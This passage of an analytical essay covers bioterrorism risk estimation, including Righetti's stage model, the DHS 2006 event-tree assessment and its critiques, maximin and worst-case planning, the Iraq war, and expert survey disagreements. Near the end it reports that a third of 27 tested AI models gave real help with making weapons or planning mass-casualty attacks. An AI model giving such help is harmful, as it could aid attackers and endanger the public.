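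The effect is smaller if only one group changes. A tenfold increase among science graduates raises the yearly chance from 0.15% to about 0.4%, while the same increase among biology PhDs raises it to 1.2%. The baseline therefore depends mostly on how often trained biologists would try to cause an epidemic. The anthrax letters are among the very few cases relevant to estimating that rate.

The effects of changes in ability and motive also multiply. Righetti found that if 10% of science graduates could do the laboratory work and nothing else changed, the median toll would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If instead the only change were that one in a million capable graduates tried each year, it would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. Ability and motive could easily rise together, because people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. Righetti allowed for this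 in the AI scenario by doubling the share of people outside the PhD group who try, but the factor of two is a guess.

### Why the medians do not multiply

An epidemic with a 0.15% yearly chance and 2.5 million deaths gives an expected loss of 3,750 lives a year. Righetti reports 2,000, which differs because it is the median, or middle result, of the simulation, while the 2.5 million is roughly an average.

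Suppose five equally likely epidemics would kill 100,000, 300,000, 1 million, 3 million and 10 million people. The median is 1 million, but the average is 2.9 million because the largest epidemic accounts for more than two-thirds of the deaths. Righetti's range for deaths is similarly lopsided. If its median is about 1 million, multiplying it by 0.15% gives 1,500 deaths a year, which is much closer to the reported 2,000.

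Adding the medians of skewed quantities also doesn't give the median of their total. Righetti's median estimates of the chance of an attack are 0.35% a year for biology PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three groups together is 1%. The combined median is higher because each group has a small chance of being far more dangerous than its median suggests, and the total is high if any one of them is.

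An official who wants the expected loss needs the average toll rather than the median. The simulated tolls ran from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, leaving out the highest and lowest 5%. A log-normal curve with the same limits, a common choice for skewed quantities, has an average of about 9,000. Using the median as the expected loss would then understate it more than fourfold. The 0.15% probability is also a median, so the average probability is higher too.

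### What the reviewers changed

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows the medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, Righetti | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.0% [0.15–13%] |
| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% [0.01–1%] | 0.6% [0.1–3.3%] |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] |
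| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 [100–68,000] | 8,000 [550–250,000] |

The medians are close, but this is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers read Righetti's draft, including its estimates and reasoning, before giving their own estimates, and Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The reviewers also disagreed with each other much more than the medians suggest. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

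One reviewer worried that the process "would compound any errors in estimation". If all six parameters are double their true values, the expected toll is 64 times too high. If three are double and three are half their true values, the errors cancel out. Breaking a problem into parts therefore helps most when different evidence supports each part, and much less when a single mood, such as alarm about AI, biases every estimate in the same direction.

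### The 2006 government assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the same method on a much larger scale in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. It adapted an approach that engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear power plants. They draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way, and multiply the probabilities along each path. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the assessment covered 28 biological agents and divided an attack into 17 stages. For each agent, the tree could in theory have 350 million paths, built from more than 5,000 probabilities. Experts supplied these probabilities, including the chances that terrorists would choose each target and each agent.

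DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its assessment. The Council's 2008 report found mathematical and statistical mistakes and far more detail than the data could support, and it advised the government not to use the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS had also rescaled the results so that the risks of the 28 agents added up to one, without publishing the number it had divided by. Readers could therefore learn that one agent was twice as dangerous as another, but not whether either would be expected to kill ten people a year or ten thousand.

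Some of DHS's mistakes were basic. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2008) examined how DHS counted repeated attacks by the same group. If each further attack succeeds with probability *s* and the group stops at its first failure, the average number of further successes is *s*/(1 − *s*), or four when *s* is 80%, but DHS used a different formula. DHS also asked experts for a range around each probability, then combined the ranges in a way that did not preserve what the experts had said.

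Washburn recommended asking for single probabilities and keeping the model simple, because the expected loss from such a tree depends only on the average of each probability. He also saw a problem with ranking agents one at a time, because a measure that works against every contagious disease might be an excellent investment but look unattractive if each disease ranked low on its own. Despite these criticisms, he called the assessment a remarkable accomplishment given the size of the task and the time available.

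The National Research Council's deepest objection was to the probabilities for terrorists' choices, and better arithmetic would not have resolved it. Unlike a hurricane, a terrorist may look for the most weakly defended target. The Council argued that the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should first work out what the attacker wants and knows about the defences, and then calculate which option the attacker would prefer.

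DHS did not accept that this made event trees unsuitable. In a note attached to its response, DHS (2008), the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt argued that every probability depends on current conditions, so analysts can estimate the chance of each attack given today's defences and estimate it again when the defences change. They also polled seven leading risk experts. Five agreed that event trees were useful for studying terrorism, and the other two wanted to supplement them with other methods.

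The poll is good evidence that the method had respectable support. It is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment, because the experts answered only about event trees in general and may not have been familiar with the assessment. The advice to estimate again after each change is sound, but following it requires analysts to predict how attackers will respond to a defence before the government pays for it, and the Council had found this analysis missing.

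### When the attacker can choose

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that the engineers' method is generally unjustified for terrorism because terrorists can research their options before deciding what to do. A simple example shows how a fixed probability can lead to the wrong decision.

Suppose an attack would kill 100 people at a railway station or 80 at a stadium. Analysts expect one attack, with a 70% chance that it will be at the station. The government can afford either to protect the station well, which would cut deaths there to 10, or to protect both places moderately, which would cut deaths to 50 at whichever is attacked.

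| Defence | Expected deaths if the 70% stays fixed | Deaths if the attacker picks the worse target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 100 |
| Station only | 31 | 80 |
| Both, moderately | 50 | 50 |

Protecting both the station and the stadium is better than protecting only the station, because an attacker who sees guards at the station goes to the stadium and kills 80 people. A model with fixed probabilities leaves out this change of target, so protecting only the station appears to save 63 lives and ranks first, ahead of protecting both.

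Asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may not solve the problem. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox wrote that the resulting probabilities may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows something the analysts do not. Suppose the government has one team of guards and tosses a coin each day to decide whether to send it to the station or to a second site. Analysts correctly predict that half of all attacks will be at the station, and conclude that half will meet guards. But if someone tells the attacker each morning where the guards are, he can always attack the other site, and no attack will meet guards. The analysts' prediction about the station is still accurate, but their conclusion is wrong because they don't know the attacker has this information.

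The objection is strongest for organised groups that can watch several targets and wait. Many lone actors have less information and fewer methods to choose from, so fixed probabilities may describe them better. But even a lone actor can abandon a plan that looks hopeless or switch to another weapon. Stronger biological safeguards might therefore reduce the risk of an epidemic without reducing the number of attacks. A switch from a pathogen to a gun would still save many lives. Restricting a single AI model would achieve much less if the attacker could get the same help from another model.

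### When the model itself may be wrong

A model with many stages can easily produce a tiny probability. Six stages with a 1% chance each give a probability of one in a trillion. But that figure is only right if the stages are correct and no other route leads to the same outcome. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when a model gives a tiny probability, the chance of a mistake in the model can matter more than the probability itself.

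Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, P(X | A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. A published estimate usually gives only P(X | A). In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's.

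The same arithmetic applies to biological attacks. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at one in ten million. An official thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has missed something important, and in that case would fall back on the 0.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey:

(0.0000001 × 0.95) + (0.003 × 0.05) ≈ 0.00015, or 0.015% a year

This is 1,500 times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

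Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. They divide errors into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
- **Model.** The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left out an important reaction, and the explosion was about twice as large as their highest prediction.
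- **Calculation.** NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

The argument is strongest when the published probability is extremely small. Discussing a later particle collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist cited probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. It concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. Righetti's 0.15% is much larger. With a 5% chance of a flaw and a fallback probability of 1% a year, it rises only to 0.19%. If the fallback is 0.01%, it falls to 0.14%.

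One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own argument might be wrong, but a reader who thought it 90% likely to be wrong would still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate about a hundredfold.

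A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. The Long Island collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in an important part of its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. When the researchers corrected for this, their limit on the risk was even lower than the original one. Finding a mistake in a safety argument is a reason to check the risk again, but it doesn't by itself show that the risk was large.

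A second, independent argument can reduce the problem, because the fallback then matters only if both arguments fail. For biological attacks, an analyst might compare a model built from stages with an estimate from the historical record. The two are only partly independent if past plots also supply some of the model's parameters, as they do in Righetti's model.

The hardest number to justify is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody had much idea what it should be for the colliders. Someone with a frightening scenario in mind could choose 10% a year, which, with a 5% chance of a flaw, would add 0.5 percentage points to any estimate of annual risk, however low. The quiet years since 2001 are evidence against a value that high, but they give little basis for choosing among lower ones.

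## Arguments for and against planning for the worst case

When nobody can justify a probability estimate, some planners do without one and prepare for the worst outcome they can identify. Critics call this worst-case thinking, but the phrase covers four different practices, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to the others.

### Four practices with one name

A planner can imagine an extreme event simply to find out what would break. In *Worst Cases* (2006), the sociologist Lee Clarke defended this practice, which he called possibilistic thinking, as a supplement to thinking in probabilities. Sandman's *Worst Case Scenarios* describes a federal rule that requires American factories to work out the worst accident they could have and tell their neighbours about it. A manager who discovers that a leak could reach a school can move the tank without first deciding how likely the leak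 is. Schneier, a critic of worst-case thinking, approved in *Imagining Threats* (2009) of a conference at which science fiction writers helped security officials to think differently. He did not approve of asking such writers to list ways to attack America.

Planners also use severe scenarios to decide how large a defence should be, but these scenarios don't show whether the defence is worth the money. Governments often use a reasonable worst case, the most severe version of an event that they still consider plausible. In 2010, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to a broader use of worst-case scenarios, as the basis for bioterrorism policy as a whole.

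Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, goes further, because it decides whether to act at all.

The fourth practice is to treat a small chance as a certainty. The journalist Ron Suskind called it the "one percent doctrine" and attributed it to Dick Cheney, the American vice president from 2001 to 2009. In November 2001, Cheney was considering the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. According to Risk Management's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012), he apparently said that if the chance was 1%, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

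Suppose a measure would prevent a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths but would itself kill 50 people. On average, it would save ten lives and kill 50 people. An official following Cheney's rule would treat the 1% chance as a certainty, expect the measure to save 1,000 lives, and go ahead. Maximin would recommend the same measure, but its defenders reserve it for cases in which nobody can estimate the probability, whereas Cheney's rule starts with a probability and then ignores it.

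The blog post *Words to Make Policy By…* reports a milder judgement by the political scientist John Mueller. He thought the doctrine was sensible in that it is often wise to prepare for damaging but unlikely events. But he thought people then forget how unlikely the events are and spend far more than the risk warrants.

### The argument for maximin

Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, and that would be absurd if the better result had a 99% chance.

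The philosopher John Rawls therefore limited the rule to special circumstances. Gardiner (2004), a philosopher who works on climate change, used Rawls's limits to say when precautions make sense. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
2. Without the precaution, one of those outcomes is unacceptable.
3. The people deciding care little about what they would give up by taking the precaution.

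If all three hold, they should take the precaution. In a fuller 2006 version, Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that only credible threats count.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein discusses an example from Gardiner that shows why the argument needs each premise. One option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take the second. But if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, the first might be better. If the worst outcome were losing a dollar, caution would be unnecessary. If the prize were a cure for a fatal illness instead of $100, giving it up would be a serious loss.

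Gardiner argued that climate change plausibly meets the conditions for using maximin. Some of its possible effects are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of the most abrupt ones. The estimated cost of stabilising emissions was about 2% of world production. Gardiner quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that such a loss would delay the income Americans expected in 2060 until 2062. Sunstein thinks it implausible that societies care so little about this cost, since rapid cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. Gardiner and Sunstein could agree about when to use maximin and still disagree about climate policy, because they value the losses differently.

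### Whether biological misuse meets the conditions

The first condition is only partly met. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophic attack by an individual are unreliable, but people know something about it. The years since 2001 without such an attack are good evidence against a yearly risk of 20%, though they barely help to distinguish a risk of 0.03% from one of 1.5%. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. He accepts that if the whole range of plausible probabilities is low, maximin could force a government to eliminate harms that everyone agrees are improbable.

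An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is unacceptable, but most precautions would not rule one out. Suppose that making DNA suppliers check their customers does as much harm each year as ten deaths. The table shows the total loss, in lives, in three situations.

| | No attack | Attack that checks would stop | Attack that checks would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 10 | 10 | 100,010 |
| No checks | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

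The worst outcome is 100,010 with checks and 100,000 without them, so maximin rules out the checks. If a precaution only makes the worst outcome less likely, maximin counts its drawbacks but not that benefit. The rule works better for measures that would limit the death toll of any epidemic, such as extra hospital capacity.

Minimax regret, a rival rule that also needs no probabilities, gives the opposite answer. Regret is the difference between the actual outcome and the best one available in that situation. The largest possible regret is 10 with checks and 99,990 without them, so the rule recommends the checks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example in which the two rules disagree. A chemical treatment might save a dying lake or might achieve nothing, and it would harm the animals that drink there. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, while minimax regret favours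 treating it.

Both rules have defenders who say theirs expresses the idea of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single decision rule can express it, and the rules' opposite advice about the lake gives that view some support. A defender of Gardiner could reply that the outcome to avoid is an epidemic that the government could have prevented. That would justify the checks, but this reasoning is closer to minimax regret than to maximin. Minimax regret also ignores probability, so it would recommend the checks even if they stopped only one attack in a trillion years.

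Whether people care little about what they would give up depends on the precaution. Customer checks come close to meeting this condition, because they mostly cause delay and paperwork. A ban on AI models that answer advanced biology questions does not meet it, because students, doctors and researchers would lose help. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This reading does not help much here, because a strict ban could also cause deaths by delaying new medicines. The case for maximin therefore has to be made separately for each precaution, and it is much stronger when people would give up little.

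Most evidence suggests that an epidemic started by one person is a credible threat. The anthrax letters apparently came from a single trained insider, and a few beginners in the Active Site trial completed laboratory tasks that model part of the work. Neither fact shows that an individual could start an epidemic, but together they are reason to take the possibility seriously. Much less evidence supports the idea that one person could kill everyone on Earth.

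Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability, if only roughly. People who use maximin because they have no probabilities therefore still need rough ones to decide which outcomes to consider.

### A worse scenario is always available

Worst-case planning has no stopping point unless planners require scenarios to be realistic. If a planner prepares for 100,000 deaths, a critic can describe an epidemic that kills ten million, and then one that kills everybody. Each new scenario becomes the worst case and can justify stricter measures than the last.

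Planners can sometimes stop considering worse scenarios once these would no longer change what they do. A supplier checks a customer the same way whether the feared epidemic would kill 100,000 people or ten million. But the amount of vaccine a government should store depends on the size of the epidemic, so the government needs some judgement of which scenarios are plausible.

A society may also face many worst cases at once. Sunstein imagines one that faces as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with ordinary dangers, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. Removing each danger is expensive. If the society follows maximin and pays to remove even one catastrophe, it may have no money left for the likely dangers. A government that adopted maximin for biological attacks would have to explain why it did not apply it to every other catastrophe that someone could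 credibly describe.

### Fear and the cost of precautions

People can be drawn to worst-case reasoning because they are afraid, rather than because the probabilities are unreliable. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) supported this with experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic, and with public reactions to anthrax, including prescriptions for the antibiotic Cipro, which most experts considered an unnecessary defence. Sunstein (2003) added that terrorists seem to understand this weakness and use it to produce fear far greater than the danger.

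This explains why a bad argument for a precaution may persuade people, but it does not show that every such argument is bad. Probability neglect means ignoring a probability that is relevant and available, whereas Gardiner sets probabilities aside only when they are unreliable. The finding counts more heavily against Cheney's rule than against maximin, though a frightened official could easily convince himself that a reliable probability was unreliable.

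Precautions can also have worst cases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors strong enough to keep hijackers out. In 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain before crashing the aircraft. Health workers faced a similar problem when the American government offered them smallpox vaccine in 2002 and 2003. Sandman's *Worst Case Scenarios* notes that a vaccinated worker ran a small risk of a serious side effect, while an unvaccinated one ran a small risk of facing a smallpox attack unprotected.

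Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, concludes that anyone who tries to be cautious about everything will be paralysed, because every option carries risks and is therefore ruled out, even doing nothing. A strict limit on biological research, for instance, could delay the vaccine for a natural epidemic. But two bad outcomes need not be equally bad. Maximin requires people to compare them, which may be easy. A delayed DNA order is usually much less serious than an epidemic, but a delayed vaccine may not be.

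Despite these objections, Sunstein supports worst-case planning in some circumstances. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he defends maximin against economists who thought that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would use it. Their objection assumes that people know the probabilities or can infer them from their own choices. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it would not cause very large losses. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

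In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) complains that worst-case thinkers consider only the possible harm and leave out the drawbacks and benefits of acting. He adds that they wrongly expect anyone who proposes an activity to prove that a disaster is impossible. Gardiner's argument avoids both faults if people apply it honestly, because they must consider what they would lose by taking the precaution, and the threat must be credible.

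Schneier also objects that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. This is a good reason to distrust an argument that describes the worst outcome of only one option. To avoid the problem, Schneier would require people who propose a change to justify it over the status quo. That works less well for AI, because releasing a more capable model and restricting it are both changes.

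### Mueller on exaggerated threats

In *Simplicity and Spook*, Mueller (2005) argues that the United States has exaggerated foreign threats since at least 1945. In 1960, for example, the CIA projected that the Soviet economy might be three times as large as the American one by 2000. Mueller also thinks that extreme events are often aberrations, not the start of a trend. When somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982 and killed seven people, American newspapers and magazines printed 125,000 stories about it, but few people copied the crime.

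Overreaction also does harm. Mueller cites an estimate that more than 1,000 Americans died on the roads between 11 September and the end of 2001 because they drove instead of flying. He also notes that Osama bin Laden boasted that he had spent $500,000 on the attacks and that they had cost the United States more than $500 billion. If terrorists want to provoke an expensive reaction, a government that plans only for the worst case may give them one.

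A history of false alarms is a good reason to question the next alarm, but it is not a fair sample because it leaves out the dangers that people underestimated. Mueller acknowledges that Americans may have underestimated Japan before the Second World War and that others underestimated Hitler. He also accepts that biological weapons could in theory kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. His suggestion that panic would do more harm than the weapons fits an agent that does not spread, such as a toxin, but an epidemic could kill large numbers of people even if nobody panicked.

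### The war in Iraq

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how much harm the fear of unconventional weapons can do. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, the national security analyst Peter Bergen describes how that fear grew. The anthrax letters contained the words "Death to America" and, until the FBI blamed Ivins, seemed to show that foreign terrorists were already using such weapons. The CIA also learned that bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb. Bin Laden claimed, almost certainly falsely, to have the nuclear material. Cheney became so worried about a chemical or biological attack that he travelled with a full protective suit.

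American leaders went to war on the assumption that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. Bergen writes that none of this was true. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war was supposed to keep Saddam's regime from arming al-Qaeda, but it helped to bring some of his former officials together with members of al-Qaeda in a new group that set off crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007.

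The death toll of the Iraq War shows what is wrong with treating a small chance as a certainty. Suppose there had been a 1% chance of a terrorist attack with Iraqi weapons, and the war was sure to prevent it. With about 204,000 deaths, the war would have saved lives on average only if the attack would have killed more than 20 million people. American leaders did not know the toll in advance, but they knew wars kill many people.

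The case is less clear evidence against maximin. A war on this scale fails Gardiner's third condition, that little is lost by taking the precaution. A leader who followed maximin would also have had to consider the worst outcome of invading. Schneier observes that someone could have argued for either choice by citing a worst case, since Saddam might have used weapons if left alone and an invasion might have spread violence across the region.

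Poor estimates also contributed to the war. Cheney's remark was about Pakistan, and many officials believed that Iraq had the weapons, so they were not simply acting on a chance they thought was tiny. An accurate estimate might have prevented the war even if their attitude to risk had stayed the same. Iraq is a warning about trusting frightening intelligence as well as about ignoring how unlikely a threat is. It is a poor guide to modest precautions such as customer checks, which a government can repeal if the fear proves unfounded.

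### Why Bergen still takes the risk seriously

Bergen thinks terrorists failed with such weapons because the work was too difficult, and that AI and synthetic biology may now make it easier, so he does not conclude that present fears are another exaggeration. He cites a study from August 2026 in which Stanford scientists used AI to design and make 16 new viruses, none of which can cause disease in people. He concedes that such work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories.

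Bergen also thinks that terrorists could use the new tools. He and a colleague studied 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks and found that more than half had attended university. Of those, more than half had studied a scientific or technical subject. In another study, former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram said that it had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this work involved weapons of mass destruction.

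Bergen also finds reason to believe the current warnings because they come from the heads of AI companies, whereas politicians raised the alarm before the Iraq war. These executives know their own models well, but they are not experts on terrorism, and a company may benefit when people think its products are powerful. The research group Tech Against Terrorism provides evidence that depends less on the executives' word. It questioned 27 AI models about such weapons and reported that a third gave real assistance with making one or planning a mass-casualty attack. The test did not measure whether anyone could carry out what the models wrote.

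### The unfamiliar and the improbable

Bergen ends with a warning from Schelling, the economist whose figures Gardiner used. In a preface to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Schelling described "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Americans had not seriously considered the attack that came, and it seemed unlikely because it was strange.

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher, makes a similar point in RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017). He writes that if police had arrested the hijackers of 11 September 2001 a week before their attack, officials might have dismissed the plot as far-fetched. He adds that it was far-fetched, but it was not unimaginable. In 1972, hijackers had threatened to fly an airliner into the nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and in the early 1980s Jenkins suggested that terrorists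 might fly one into a large building.

Jenkins had raised the attack only as a possibility and does not claim to have predicted it. He warns that people often mistake possibilities for forecasts. Suppose that in August 2001 analysts had listed 1,000 equally strange plots, one of which was about to happen. They would have been right to call each plot improbable, but wrong to conclude that none would occur. They also could not have treated all 1,000 as certain. But they might have noticed that many of the plots depended on getting into a cockpit, and that a stronger door would hinder all of those. Clarke's exercises are meant to find this kind of weakness.

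After the attack, analysts made the opposite mistake. The death toll of the worst terrorist attacks had risen about tenfold every 10 to 15 years between 1970 and 2001. Many people assumed the rise would continue, which would have required biological or nuclear weapons. Jenkins found that by 2017 terrorists had instead carried out many more small attacks. Mueller thinks something similar happened after Pearl Harbor, when Americans overcorrected and began to overestimate their enemies.

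An epidemic started by one person would be unfamiliar in Schelling's sense, so its resemblance to a film plot is not evidence against it. But Schelling's warning does not show that it is likely. Most strange scenarios never happen, and an analyst needs evidence about skill and motive to judge whether this one is an exception.

### Giving the worst case extra weight

Maximin gives all the weight to the worst outcome, while expected loss weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule between the two, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability but still gives good outcomes some weight.

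In one of her illustrations, the better outcome gets a weight equal to the square of its probability, and the worse outcome gets the rest. Take the epidemic with a 0.3% yearly chance of killing 100,000 people. The chance of no epidemic is 0.997, and its square is about 0.994. That leaves a weight of 0.006 for the epidemic:

weighted loss = 0.006 × 100,000 = 600 lives a year

This is twice the expected loss of 300 lives. An official who treated the epidemic as certain would put the loss at 100,000. Buchak's rule can therefore justify spending more than the expected loss would, but not unlimited spending.

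The choice of the square is arbitrary. Buchak thinks that reasonable people can give bad outcomes quite different weights, though she would call someone overcautious for turning down a much-loved career in music that had a 98% chance of success. When people decide for others whose attitudes to risk they do not know, she thinks they should give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. That would apply to an official who regulates AI or DNA on behalf of millions of strangers.

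This rule still needs a probability, and *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes a separate reason for caution when nobody can give a precise one. A planner might then assume an unfavourable probability. If credible estimates run from 0.03% to 1.5% a year, the planner would use 1.5%, for an expected loss of 1,500 lives. Also giving the epidemic extra weight by Buchak's method raises the figure to about 3,000, which is ten times the original 300 but still far below 100,000. The result depends heavily on the highest estimate the planner considers credible. If the planner believed a single expert who said 10%, the figure would rise to 19,000.

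## Why experts give such different probabilities

A planner who wants to use the highest credible estimate must first decide which experts are credible. Experts have put the chance of a biological disaster anywhere from about one in a million per year to certainty within ten years. Some were answering different questions, but answers to the same question in the same survey have also differed by a factor of more than 100.

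### What the surveys asked

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent 21 questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 security specialists he and his staff had picked. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that 85 replied. One question asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within ten years. The 79 answers to it ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 20% and a mean of 32.6%.

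In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked 59 experts a similar question. The US government had paused funding for some influenza research while it weighed the risks, and Boddie and colleagues argued that nobody could judge the security risk of such work without first estimating how likely biological weapons were to threaten the country. The experts' estimates for the next ten years ranged from 1% to 100%, with a mean of 57.5%.

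In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions and tried to change one another's minds. Bridget Williams, in an account written with the Institute, gives their estimates of the chance that disease will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median estimate was 0.012% among superforecasters and 1.01% among experts on biological risk, about 84 times as high. Engineered pathogens accounted for most of both figures. But only seven of the biological risk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk, so the 1.01% figure is weak evidence of what biosecurity specialists in general believe.

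The gap between experts and superforecasters nearly disappeared in the Institute's 2025 study. Williams and colleagues asked both groups for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The 46 experts, more than half of whom had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, gave a median answer of 0.3%. Their median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The 22 superforecasters gave similar answers.

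MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 specialists, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk. One category covered the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons of every kind and other mass harm. The specialists' mean estimate was a 21% chance that such uses would lead to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took new precautions.

| Survey | Event | Period | Typical answer | Equivalent per year |
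|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Major biological terrorist attack | 10 years | 20% (median) | 2.2% |
| Expert panel, 2015 | Large biological attack | 10 years | 57.5% (mean) | 8.2% |
| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters | Human extinction through disease | To 2100 | 0.012% (median) | 0.00015% |
| Tournament, 2022, biological risk experts | Human extinction through disease | To 2100 | 1.01% (median) | 0.013% |
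| Expert panel, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 1 year | 0.3% (median) | 0.3% |
| AI specialists, 2026 | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | 5 years | 21% (mean) | 4.6% |

The highest yearly figure is more than 50,000 times the lowest. Most of that gap exists because the figures are for different events, and an attack with many victims is far more likely than human extinction. The disagreement within each survey is harder to explain.

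### Forecasts whose time has run out

The ten-year forecast period in the Lugar survey ended in 2015, and the 2015 panel's ended in 2025. Nobody is publicly known to have carried out an attack of the kind either survey described.

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The median forecast in Lugar's survey scores 0.04 and the mean scores 0.11. The mean forecast of the 2015 panel scores 0.33, which is worse than a forecast of 50%.

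A single question of this kind is a poor test, though, because the lowest forecast always scores best when nothing happens. A drunk driver who says there is no chance of a crash on the way home will usually score better than a passenger who says one in 50. Only the people who told Lugar an attack was certain have been proved wrong.

The mean of 32.6% survives even a much longer silence. If the risk had stayed at that level after the ten years were up, the chance of no attack in the 18 years to mid-2023 would have been:

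(1 − 0.326)^(18/10) = 0.49

Someone who believed the mean should therefore have given 18 years without the event a probability of about one half. The probability of reaching December 2026 without it was only slightly lower, at 0.43. A forecaster who had given the same event a 0.3% chance each year would have given 18 years without it a probability of 0.95. Its absence favours the lower forecast by a factor of about two, which is not enough to settle an argument between people whose initial estimates were far apart.

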